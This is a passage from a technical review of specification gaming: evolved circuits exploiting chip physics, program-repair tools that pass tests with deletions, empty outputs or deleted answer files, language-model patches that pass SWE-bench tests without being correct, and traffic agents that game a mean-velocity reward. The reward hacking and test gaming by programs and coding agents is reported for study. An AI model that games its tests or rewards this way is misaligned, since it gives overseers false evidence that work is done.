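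Measurements and trials on real robots take time, wear down the hardware and can break it when a search tries out bad movements, according to *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019). An early Khepera experiment that Jakobi cites took 65 hours to evolve obstacle avoidance on the robot itself. During the camera robot's 200 trials, its motors jammed and its software crashed often enough that someone had to watch throughout.

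Newer methods use such trials to correct the simulator, whereas the Paris team used them to judge it. In *ASAP* (2025), a humanoid first learns a movement in simulation and then performs it in the real world. The researchers use the recordings to train a model that compensates for the difference in dynamics, then continue training the policy with that correction. *FADA* points out that such corrections can only be as good as the form chosen for them. Mouret and colleagues had raised this limit in 2013 as a reason to learn where a simulator fails rather than rebuild it.

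*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) likewise uses learned dynamics to adapt policies for legged robots, and leaves the safe collection of real-world data to future work. Trials of movements the simulator gets wrong are likely to be the most informative, but they are also the most likely to make a robot fall. A fall can be expensive on a full-sized humanoid, though it costs little on a small robot built from a kit.

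## Circuits and soft robots evolved with fewer design rules

A trial on a reconfigurable chip takes seconds and does no damage, unlike a trial on a real robot. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, therefore scored each circuit on the chip itself instead of in a simulator. He also dropped most of the rules that human circuit designers follow. The search found a working circuit that those rules would have excluded, so the experiment is a standard example of how restricting the design space can hurt a search. But the circuit worked less well on other chips, a kind of problem the rules are meant to prevent.

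### A tone detector without a clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose wiring a computer can rewrite. It had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each linked to its four neighbours. A cell could compute a simple logical function of the signals reaching it, pass a signal through, or do both. Thompson limited the search to a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, set the functions and connections in that corner.

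The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks while the input is high. Thompson supplied no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responded in under five nanoseconds, while the slower wave took a millisecond to repeat, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not overcome that difference in timescale.

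Designers also want a clock because the transistors in a cell take a moment to settle fully on or off, and until they do, the voltage can be anything. If signals can travel round a loop at any time, a cell's inputs may change before it settles, and the circuit no longer behaves like logic. Designers of ordinary digital circuits therefore let signals complete a loop only on the tick of a clock. Thompson imposed neither this rule nor the other usual one, which is to divide a circuit into modules with few connections between them so that a person can understand one module at a time.

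The search still had some hard limits. It could not use cells outside the corner or the chip's longer wires. The connections inside the chip run in only one direction, so no string of bits could join two outputs and burn something out. This made it safe to try any string. Withholding the clock removed a resource as well as a rule, and Thompson did not run the same search with clocked designs for comparison.

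Each circuit heard ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An instrument added up the output voltage over each burst, and the score was proportional to

|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|.

The constants k₁ and k₂ differed by about 0.7%. When they were equal, a circuit that just copied its input to its output scored slightly above zero, because the instrument gave slightly different totals for the two tones. The search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson chose the constants so that copying scored exactly zero, changing the objective to compensate for an error in the evaluator.

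Earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. Adding up the actual voltage rewarded much smaller improvements. The search kept 50 circuits and ran for 5,000 generations at five seconds per test, which took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between the two voltages with no visible delay or stray pulses.

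### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. He traced the wires back from the output and found that about half the grid had no path to it. A program then fixed cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and released any cell whose loss made the circuit worse. Thirty-two cells could not be fixed without hurting performance, including several with no path to the output.

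Holding the unconnected cells in one corner constant caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Two active signals passed through another cell, but no neighbour used the result of that cell's own logical function. Holding this unused result constant still severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis supports the idea that they affect timing, because the cells lie on or beside the routes of signals whose delays are critical, and changing those delays in a simulation has a similar effect.

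How the circuit measures time is harder to explain. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, its feedback loops lock into a fixed state, and repeated measurements found no activity for the rest of the pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the circuit produces the correct output for the pulse's length. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behavior. One guess is that a stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

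A designer following the usual rules would never have considered this circuit. Thompson thinks a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task, but concedes that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

Thompson (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, makes a more direct comparison by evolving a robot controller on reconfigurable hardware with and without orthodox design constraints. Without the constraints, evolution could set whether each signal was synchronized to the clock. The resulting controller mixed clocked and unclocked signals, and behaved in ways that a fully clocked controller with so few parts could not. Thompson concludes that evolution can reach circuits beyond conventional design, but treats the idea that they are better in practice as a working hypothesis.

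### Heat and other chips

The tone detector had no clock, so its only time reference was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. During evolution the chip stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out briefly. He then cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and the 1 kHz output started to flicker.

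Moving the circuit to another region of the same chip cut its score by about 7%. A different member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, repeated this kind of experiment on modern hardware. The manufacturer had withdrawn Thompson's chip, and makers of later chips kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret until outsiders reverse-engineered a cheap model. The team evolved an unclocked oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two produced no output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original chip's. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several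 orders of magnitude and then the output stopped.

The chips did not differ much. A simple oscillator that the team designed by hand ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz on four of them, a spread of about 6%. The evolved circuit was evidently more sensitive to these small differences than the hand-designed one.

The modern chip also required more restriction. Thompson's corner needed 1,800 configuration bits, but the 96 blocks available to Whitley and colleagues had 864 bits each, or about 83,000 in total. The team judged this space too large to search in a reasonable time, so they limited each block to one logical function of signals from at most two of its eight neighbours. Nine bits per block are enough to specify two neighbours and one of the 16 possible functions of two signals. Nobody knows what this limit excluded, because the team did not try searching the full space.

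Free wiring can also produce an outright exploit. Paul Layzell, who worked with Thompson, tried to evolve an oscillator and got a circuit with no internal feedback to generate the signal. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes how the circuit picked up the hum radiated by a nearby computer and passed it to the oscilloscope. The tone detector did work, though only under narrow conditions, whereas this circuit was a radio and would have been useless without the computer running nearby. Testing it in another room would have been simpler than banning radios in advance, since almost any length of wire can act as an aerial.

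### Tests on several chips

Thompson proposed a version of that test. Each candidate would run on about ten chips from different production batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and would be scored on its performance across all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so testing would take no longer, but the search would be no faster because each candidate needs all ten chips.

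Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, evolved a tone detector across a range of operating conditions. They supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuit could use or ignore. At that rate, a 1 kHz wave stays high for 3,000 ticks and a 10 kHz wave for 300. The evolved circuit used the clock, and a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, so it did not depend on the quirks of one chip. It was still full of transient signals, and Thompson suggested that it was a valid digital design of a kind human designers would not produce.

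Testing under several conditions corrects the evaluator, as Jakobi's varied robot simulators did, and leaves every circuit available to the search. The clock was a separate change that enlarged the design space and provided a time reference independent of the cells' temperature. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the robustness came from the varied tests and how much from the clock.

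The objective still has to combine each circuit's scores from different chips. Suppose one circuit scores 1 on nine chips and 0 on the tenth, while a second scores 0.88 on all ten. Averaging favours the first, more fragile circuit, 0.90 to 0.88, while scoring each circuit on its worst chip favours the second, 0.88 to 0.

Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, instead made evolved circuits portable with a strict design rule. Their chip could be rewritten only about 10,000 times, so they scored candidates in a logic simulator and forbade feedback. Without feedback loops, the final output does not depend on how fast each gate responds, and any working chip of that type gives the same answer as the simulator after a short delay. They used this method to evolve a small switching circuit. The same rule would have made Thompson's task impossible, because a circuit without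 feedback has no memory. Its settled output depends only on whether the input is high or low at that moment, and both tones are high half the time.

### Soft robots with one to four materials

Thompson's experiments show that good designs can break the usual rules, but they offer few comparisons between smaller and larger design spaces. Cheney and colleagues made such a comparison with their simulated soft robots by varying the number of materials available for the cubes. They ran 35 searches for each number of materials, each with 30 robots per generation for 1,000 generations.

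With one material, every cube was muscle that swelled and shrank in a fixed rhythm. The second material was soft and passive, the third was muscle that swelled when the first shrank, and the fourth was stiff and passive, like bone.

Each of the 1,000 places in the grid could be empty or hold one of the permitted materials. One material allowed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁰¹, and four allowed 5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹. (If a robot came out in several parts, the program kept only the central piece.) Any robot made from one material is also possible with four, so the best robot in the larger space must be at least as fast as the best in the smaller one, but a search might have more trouble finding it.

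Adding a second material and then a third increased how far the robots travelled, with p-values below 2 × 10⁻⁶. Adding a fourth made no significant difference (p = 0.68). With only one material, the robots could do little more than jump or bounce, and progress stopped early. The second material allowed more complex jumps and a gait in which an L-shaped body flexed at its bend, and the third made most of the remaining gaits possible. Only a few robots made good use of the stiff material, including one that had bone-like supports in its legs and galloped like a horse.

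In this experiment, a hard limit on materials measurably reduced how far the robots travelled, and the larger design space was not too big to search effectively. But all the distances come from simulation, and some of the team's robots had exploited the same simulator by vibrating. More kinds of muscle may also give a search more ways to exploit errors in the simulated physics, which this experiment did not test.

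Penalties had a different effect. Cheney and colleagues tried penalizing robots for their muscle cubes, for all their cubes, or for the contacts between cubes. Robots penalized for muscle used more passive tissue. Three gaits, including one in which the robot flapped a pair of wing-like arms, evolved in some of the searches with a penalty but in none without one. Only the muscle penalty significantly lowered the final score, and part of that drop was automatic because the penalty was included in the score.

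### Two encodings of the same grid

The same study compared two ways to describe a robot with all four materials available. The *direct encoding* listed five numbers for each place in the grid, 5,000 in total. One number determined whether a cube was present, and the other four determined its material. The other encoding used a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a small network of mathematical functions. For each place, the network took the three coordinates and the distance from the centre as inputs. One output determined whether there was a cube, and the largest of four others determined its material.

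Because the network uses smooth functions, neighbouring cubes tend to get the same material. A bell curve can make the two sides of a body symmetrical, and a sine wave can repeat a part. The robots from these networks had large patches of muscle and support, and they far outperformed the directly encoded robots. The materials in the directly encoded robots looked randomly scattered, and their speed barely improved over 1,000 generations.

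The networks did better because they concentrated the search on orderly bodies and made useful changes easier. They did not give the search a larger space, since the direct encoding can describe every possible arrangement, including any that a network can produce. Suppose a robot needs a solid block of muscle three cubes wide in each direction. If each of the 27 cubes gets one of four materials at random, the chance that they all match is (1/4)²⁶, or about one in 4.5 quadrillion. Changing one weight in a network can switch the whole block from one kind of muscle to the other, whereas the direct encoding needs 27 separate changes, and part of the block pulls against the rest until the last one is made.

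The two methods also used different search algorithms. The direct encoding used a standard genetic algorithm from a software library, while the networks used NEAT, which starts with simple networks and gradually adds to them. This probably contributed to the difference in results, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the encoding alone.

Cheney and colleagues also challenged several scientists to design a fast robot by hand from the same materials. None of them beat the evolved robots, though the group was too small for a proper test.

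### A route through forbidden designs

A *stepping stone* is a design that nobody wants for its own sake but that is a small change away from a better one. A hard limit on the design space can remove stepping stones even when it permits the best design.

In a hypothetical example, five designs, A to E, score 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and every other design scores zero. Each of the five differs from the next by one bit. The search starts at A, and a rule forbids C. The best design, E, obeys the rule, but the only path to it that avoids zero-scoring designs goes through C.

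The mutation rate in Thompson's experiment gives an estimate of the delay. Each bit flipped with a probability of 2.7/1,800, or 0.0015, and every generation had 49 new circuits. If all 49 are copies of the current best design, and other mutations do no harm, a particular one-bit change appears about once in 14 generations. Without the rule, the four steps from A to E take about 54 generations. If the rule forbids C, two particular bits have to flip in the same copy to get from B to D, which happens about once in 9,000 generations, nearly twice the length of Thompson's whole run. If the rule forbids D as well, three bits have to flip in the same copy, which happens about once in six million generations.

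A penalty on C doesn't necessarily stop the search from passing through it. Taking half a point off C leaves it at 3.5, still better than B. Taking off two points puts it below B, but it can still breed. In Thompson's search, a mid-ranked circuit had half as many offspring on average as the best one. Heavier penalties make the search less likely to pass through C, and a penalty that always ranks C last comes close to forbidding it.

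The tone detector probably evolved through circuits that mostly copied their input to their output. Such copying was a known trap, and an engineer might reasonably have banned it. At generation 220, the best circuit was basically a copier, with a faint high-frequency ripple on the upper half of the wave. At generation 650, it still copied the 10 kHz tone but had begun to hold its output steady for the other tone. A strict ban on copying could have removed both circuits. The adjusted score gave no credit for plain copying but still rewarded a copier whose output differed slightly between the two tones.

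A limit can also exclude the best design. In automatic program repair, for example, the correct patch may lie outside the set of edits a tool can make, and searching longer will not find it. On the map, by contrast, a big enough mutation would eventually reach E.

### Minimal criteria for breeding

Forbidding a region speeds up a search if the region is a dead end. The objective can lead a search into one, as Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue. Suppose a robot in a maze scores more the closer it gets to the exit in a straight line. The search will favour robots that drive into a dead end beside the exit, when the real route first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley call this *deception*. Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the exit and scores each robot on how much its behaviour differs from what earlier robots did:

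novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k.

Here d₁ to d_k are the distances from the robot's behaviour to the k most similar behaviours seen so far. If the behaviour is the place where the robot stops, stopping in the dead end scores low once several robots have done so, and the search moves on to other parts of the maze.

Most new behaviours are useless, though. If a 10-metre square maze opens onto a surrounding field 50 metres square, 96% of the places where a robot could stop are outside the maze, and novelty search may spend most of its time on them. The same two researchers addressed this in 2010 with *minimal criteria novelty search*, in which a candidate that fails a basic requirement cannot breed, however new its behaviour is. In this example, the requirement could be that the robot finishes inside the maze. On the two maze tasks they tried, the method found solutions more consistently than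 plain novelty search or ordinary objective-based search.

Only candidates that meet the criterion can become parents, so the search can stall if none do. If one random candidate in a thousand meets it, a starting population of 50 has a 95% chance of containing none, and selection then has no basis for favoring any candidate. The search may need to start from a candidate evolved beforehand to meet the criterion. Whitley and colleagues had a mild form of this problem, because most random circuits left the output pin unconnected and scored zero. They sampled a few dozen circuits until one scored above zero, then built the first population from it. At 3.5 seconds to load each circuit, finding one that met a one-in-a-million requirement would have taken about 40 days.

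The requirement is also difficult to choose, because one that is too loose leaves useless behaviours in and one that is too strict removes stepping stones. A later variant, progressive minimal criteria novelty search, sets a minimum score that starts at the lowest possible value, so the search needs no special candidate to begin, and rises as the population improves. But the minimum uses the ordinary objective, so it can bring deception back. In the maze with a dead end beside the exit, a rising minimum would eventually prevent robots that had only begun the long way round from breeding.

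*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) avoids a fixed test by evolving mazes along with the agents that must solve them. It uses a minimal criterion but keeps no record of past behaviours. A single run produced a wide variety of increasingly complex mazes, along with agents that could solve them. A maze only slightly different from one an agent has already solved is presumably a manageable next step.

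A designer can also apply a limit only at the end, letting the search pass freely through forbidden designs and then rejecting any final candidate that breaks the rule. The Paris group did this with its quadruped's gaits, applying a cutoff for transferability only after the last generation. On the map, C could breed and E would pass the final check. However, a search with no reason to leave the forbidden region may end there, leaving the designer with no permissible candidate. Waiting until the end also works only if trying a forbidden design does no harm, which is true of a simulated robot that falls over but not of a real one that drives into a wall.

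## Automatic program repair with larger and smaller sets of edits

Automatic program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. A *generate-and-validate* system starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. It proposes edits, or *patches*, runs the tests on each edited program and keeps a patch that passes. The edits it can propose make up its design space. GenProg, an early such system, evolves its patches, using the number of tests a program passes as the fitness function.

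Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output came to the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. One evolved program deleted the files. With nothing to compare, the test code gave perfect scores to that program and the rest of the population. In a third project, the researchers capped processor time to stop runaway programs, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

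The researchers eventually got working programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours. The sorting tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, and one more test would have added that requirement to the objective. The file comparison was faulty because it did not count a missing file as a failure. Denying programs permission to delete files would also have worked there, as a hard limit. The same choice between fixing the evaluator and restricting the program arises with coding agents that tamper with their tests. A limit on elapsed time would have ruled out the sleeping programs.

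### Plausible and correct patches

A *plausible* patch passes every test in the suite. A *correct* patch fixes the fault on all inputs, including those no test covers, and introduces no new fault. Passing the tests is the proxy and correctness is the true objective, so a plausible but wrong patch is an exploit of the proxy.

Most of the early results were exploits of this kind. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) reports that a re-examination of GenProg's patches found only 5 of 110 plausible ones correct. Most of the plausible patches from GenProg and two similar systems amounted to deleting part of the program. This works because a fault is often in code that a failing test runs and few passing tests use, so deleting the code can remove the failure without causing another test to fail. Kali, a system that can only remove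 functionality, did at least as well as these more elaborate systems.

Because of errors in the scripts that ran the tests, some patches were accepted without passing them. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, add that in the set-up for the programming language PHP, the patched interpreter was used in checking its own test results.

Making the tests stricter, with at most two extra tests per fault, eliminated all of GenProg's wrong patches and left the five correct ones. But GenProg then repaired almost nothing, because the edits it could make did not include the right repairs for most faults.

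### Sixteen sets of edits

Long and Rinard studied what happens when a system can make more kinds of edit. They used two of their own systems, SPR and Prophet, which share a design space but try patches in different orders. Both rank the program's statements by how likely each is to contain the fault, favouring statements that run in failing tests but not in passing ones. They then apply a fixed list of changes to the top-ranked statements and run the tests. One such change turns `if (C)` into `if (C && P)`, so that a block of code runs only when an extra condition P also holds.

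The baseline space covered the top 200 statements, and P could only test whether a value did or did not equal a constant. Long and Rinard varied three things:

- the number of statements (100, 200, 300 or 2,000);
- whether P could also use "less than" and "greater than" and compare two variables;
- whether a replacement value could be a small formula rather than a single variable or constant.

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 spaces. They examined all 16 for each of 69 real faults in eight large open-source programs, and found that 24 of the faults had a correct patch in at least one space. They then ran both systems in every space on those 24 faults, which took 768 runs of up to 12 hours each. Correctness was unusually easy to judge because every correct patch in these spaces was small and matched the developers' own repair.

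The table covers only faults for which the space contained a correct patch, so the last three columns in each row add up to the first.

| System and space | Correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | Nothing found in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, baseline | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Prophet, baseline | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
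| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest space contained correct patches for five more faults, but Prophet found a correct patch first for nine fewer faults. No enlarged space beat the baseline for either system. Shrinking the space also hurt. With no other extension, Prophet found a correct patch first for 12 faults with 100 statements, 15 with 200, 14 with 300 and 11 with 2,000.

Long and Rinard identify two reasons why a larger search space can make correct patches harder to find. A larger space takes longer to test, and on average the largest one held more than ten times as many patch templates as the baseline. A larger space also contains more wrong patches that pass the tests, and a system that stops at the first plausible patch never reaches a correct one further down the list. Weak tests also lengthen testing, since a system can drop a patch at its first failed test but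 has to run the whole suite on a patch that passes.

The kind of edit mattered as well as the number. At 200 statements, the richer replacement values added a correct patch for one more fault and left Prophet's total at 15. The richer conditions added no correct patches, but Prophet came across four times as many plausible ones and its total fell to 11. A flexible condition can single out the failing test's input and leave everything else alone, which is often enough to pass. (SPR's total stayed at 11 with either extension.)

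### Programs with more tests

The php interpreter had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any of the other seven programs. The search spaces explored for php typically held tens of plausible patches for each correct one, compared with hundreds to a thousand for the other programs. For three php faults, the correct patches were the only ones the systems tried that passed the tests.

This compares different programs, so something else about php could account for part of the difference. But Prophet's failures in the largest space fit the explanation that strong tests limited the exploits without making a huge space quick to search. On php, the number of faults where its first patch was correct fell from ten to four. Nearly all of that loss came from searches that ran out of time and found nothing, which rose from none to five, while faults where the first patch was wrong rose only from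 three to four. On the other programs, faults where the first patch was wrong rose from one to seven, and searches that found nothing rose from none to two.

### One correct patch among 201

Suppose a space holds 20,000 candidate patches. Of these, 201 pass the tests, and one of the 201 is correct. If the system tries patches in random order and keeps the first that passes, it picks the correct one with probability 1/201. A developer who reads the first ten that pass finds it with probability 10/201.

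| Change | Plausible patches | First one is correct | Correct one in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Halve the space, keeping the correct patch | 101 | 1% | 10% |
| Add tests that reject nine in ten wrong patches | 21 | 5% | 48% |
| Both | 11 | 9% | 91% |

Halving the space doubles the chance only if the correct patch is still in it. A designer who discarded half the edits blindly would lose the correct patch half the time, and the overall chance would stay at 0.5%. To raise the chance, the limit has to reflect some knowledge of where correct patches are likely to be. Long and Rinard's ranking of statements reflected such knowledge. Going from 2,000 statements down to 200 removed more than nine-tenths of the templates but lost the correct patch for only one fault out of 20.

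Stricter tests have a similar risk. If the new tests had a 10% chance of rejecting the correct patch, the 5% in the table would become about 4%.

With perfect tests, a smaller space still helps because the system can search a larger share of it in the time available. Suppose only the correct patch passes, and the system can test 1,000 candidates an hour for 12 hours. It tests 12,000 of the 20,000 candidates and finds the patch 60% of the time. In a half-sized space that still contains the patch, it always succeeds. The restriction therefore adds 40 percentage points, compared with half a point under weak tests.

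### Faults with no correct patch in any space

For 45 of the 69 faults, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. Any patch that passed the tests for one of these faults was therefore wrong, and searching longer or in a better order could not have helped. SPR and Prophet try edits separately instead of building on earlier ones, so these repairs failed because the spaces lacked the correct patches themselves, not stepping stones toward them.

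Repairs that exist only in the enlarged spaces can require much more searching. One of the five faults that only these spaces could repair, in the web server lighttpd, needed a change to the statement ranked 1,926th, so a system has to consider nearly ten times the baseline number of statements to include it.

A better objective cannot produce a correct repair that lies outside the allowed edits either. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, which rejects patches that cause crashes or memory errors. It caught 321 of 427 wrong patches in one collection, but building it into SPR produced only one additional correct repair. Extra tests can even hinder repair. If a tool generates them by recording the faulty program's current behaviour, some will pass only if the fault remains.

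Long and Rinard suggest using smaller sets of edits for particular kinds of fault. Their example is ClearView, which learns conditions that hold while a program runs normally and, when an attack violates one, proposes patches to restore it. In a test on Firefox, ClearView stopped attacks on nine of ten security holes and needed at most three candidate patches for each. The test counted a patch as successful if the attack failed and the browser kept running, which is a weaker standard than a correct repair.

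### Ranking patches by what human repairs look like

A system can also leave every edit available and try the more likely ones first. SPR does this with hand-written rules, such as trying changes to an existing condition before inserting new statements. Prophet fits a model to features of successful human patches and the code around them, then uses it to estimate how likely a new patch is to be correct. This estimate is in effect a second term in the objective, based on information the tests do not contain.

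Prophet found correct patches for 15 faults in the baseline space and SPR found 11, a difference due to Prophet's learned order. Long and Rinard also calculated what a developer would gain from reading up to ten plausible patches per fault. Outside php, Prophet's order gave correct patches for five faults, compared with an expected 2.1 for the same patches in random order. On php, the figures were 11 and 10.4. Ranking helped most where the tests were weak, because strong tests had already removed most of the patches that ranking would have moved down.

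Later researchers built separate tools to identify wrong patches after the search. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these tools with choosing patches at random. Random choice did better in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the tool. On patches from ten older repair systems, the most accurate tool rejected 87% of the wrong patches but kept only 45% of the correct ones.

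A filter with those rates would help on a long list. With the 201 patches above, it would raise the chance of picking the correct one from 0.5% to about 1.7%. But lists are often short. In the experiment that supplied these patches, the median after three hours was two distinct patches per system and fault. If one of two patches is correct, a developer choosing at random picks it half the time. With the filter, the developer picks it only about 42% of the time, and nearly half the time the filter rejects both.

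### Language models and tests that miss wrong patches

Long and Rinard's figures come from an earlier generation of tools. Language models now write patches directly, without a fixed list of edits, so their design space is close to unlimited. Their training on human code serves much of the same purpose as Prophet's ranking. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) reports that 89.6% of the correct patches from the models it tested were among the first 30 candidates, and that generating more brought diminishing returns. In the data that Williams and colleagues used, 37% of the plausible patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model tuned for repair, were correct, compared with 16% for the older systems.

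Plausible but wrong patches are still common. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in 12 Python projects, and from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-checked tasks. A model receives the report and the code, and its patch counts as a success if it passes the tests from the developers' repair.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches from three systems that had passed on the Verified tasks. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed for each repair. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They also had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the human repair, and 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently. They inspected 77 such patches and found 22 wrong, 4 correct and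 51 uncertain, so different behavior does not always mean that a patch is wrong.

One wrong patch resembles the deletions of a decade earlier. When automatic evaluation was off, the mathematics library SymPy failed to create points, giving an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates.

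Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests more aggressively. A language model wrote tests for untested code near each repair, then wrote deliberately wrong patches and added tests to catch any that passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously successful patches from 30 leading agents, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, 25 patches that failed to convert a database password to text had passed because the original test only used a password that was already text.

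Some of the stronger tests were too strict at first. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the team found that an added test required a detail of the human repair that a valid alternative could lack. The team revised or removed those tests. Excluding these tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%, so most of the effect does not depend on them.

Other errors came from the evaluator. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and repaired the parser that reads the test results, and found 169 wrong patches on the Verified leaderboard that had counted as passes. According to Wu and colleagues, repairing the parser alone changed the outcome for 79 patches.

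Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it stopped using the Verified set in February 2026 because models had increasingly seen its problems in training, and it recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Some tests reject working patches over details missing from the instructions, while others accept incomplete repairs.

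Human reviewers apply a broader standard than any of these tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human repairs that had actually been merged, so METR measured the models against that rate. Even so, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these broke other code or failed to solve the problem, but others were only badly written. The models also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would.

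An agent can also write its own tests and revise its patch until it passes them, which optimizes the proxy harder. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks that checked patches against generated tests and then against withheld ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 initial patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the withheld tests. After rounds of revision, 251 passed the generated tests, and 64 of those failed the withheld tests. The revisions added 8 patches that passed both sets and 14 that passed only the generated tests. With GPT-4o, they added 9 and 13, respectively.

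## Limits on actions in a traffic simulator and a cleaning gridworld

A repair tool can produce only what its list of edits allows. A reinforcement learner's available actions limit it in a similar way, and a designer can narrow its design space by making those actions coarser or removing some.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent sets the acceleration of the rest. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the cars' mean velocity. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly, while larger ones kept the merging car stopped on the ramp.

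A hypothetical example shows how this is rewarded. Nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each has 1.2 km to travel, and the trial ends after 300 seconds.

| | Car merges | Car stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each highway car | 20 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Mean velocity** | 19.5 m/s | 21.6 m/s |
| Commute of each highway car | 60 s | 50 s |
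| Commute of the ramp car | 80 s | 300 s |
| **Mean commute** | 62 s | 75 s |

Stopping the car takes 15 m/s off the total speed and adds 4 m/s for each of the nine other cars, or 36 m/s. With only three cars on the highway, the gain would be 12 m/s, so merging would score higher. Mean velocity counts a stopped car as zero however long it waits, while its commute keeps growing. In this example, the mean commute is longer than with merging once the car has waited 170 seconds.

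Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. A designer who had tried only small networks would have seen a car that merged smoothly, with no sign of the problem that appeared in larger ones. Similarly, the results of the lighter of the two lens algorithms showed no sign of the 23-metre lens.

### Coarser accelerations

Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the agent could control its cars. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step ε, so an output of 0.37 m/s² would become 0.4 with a step of 0.1, and zero with a step of 1. Rounding is a hard limit because it removes every acceleration between those multiples.

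Limiting actions to coarser steps raised the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly constant. A designer who could see only the proxy would therefore have had no reason to prefer coarse steps to fine ones.

This is thin evidence for restricting actions in general. It comes from one environment and one network size, and Pan and colleagues ran the experiment to check that more capable agents exploit proxies more, not to test a remedy. They also don't explain the effect. Rounding doesn't rule out the known exploit, since a car can still brake to a halt in coarse steps. They found a similar but weaker pattern when they varied what an agent could observe. In the pandemic simulator, testing fewer people for infection left the proxy about the same and the true reward slightly higher.

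A minimum speed on the ramp might keep the car from stopping there, but the rule would need an exception for when merging is dangerous, and designers would have to anticipate the exploit. If commute time can be measured, replacing mean velocity with it is the more natural fix, because the fault is in the objective.

### A robot that can hide the dirt

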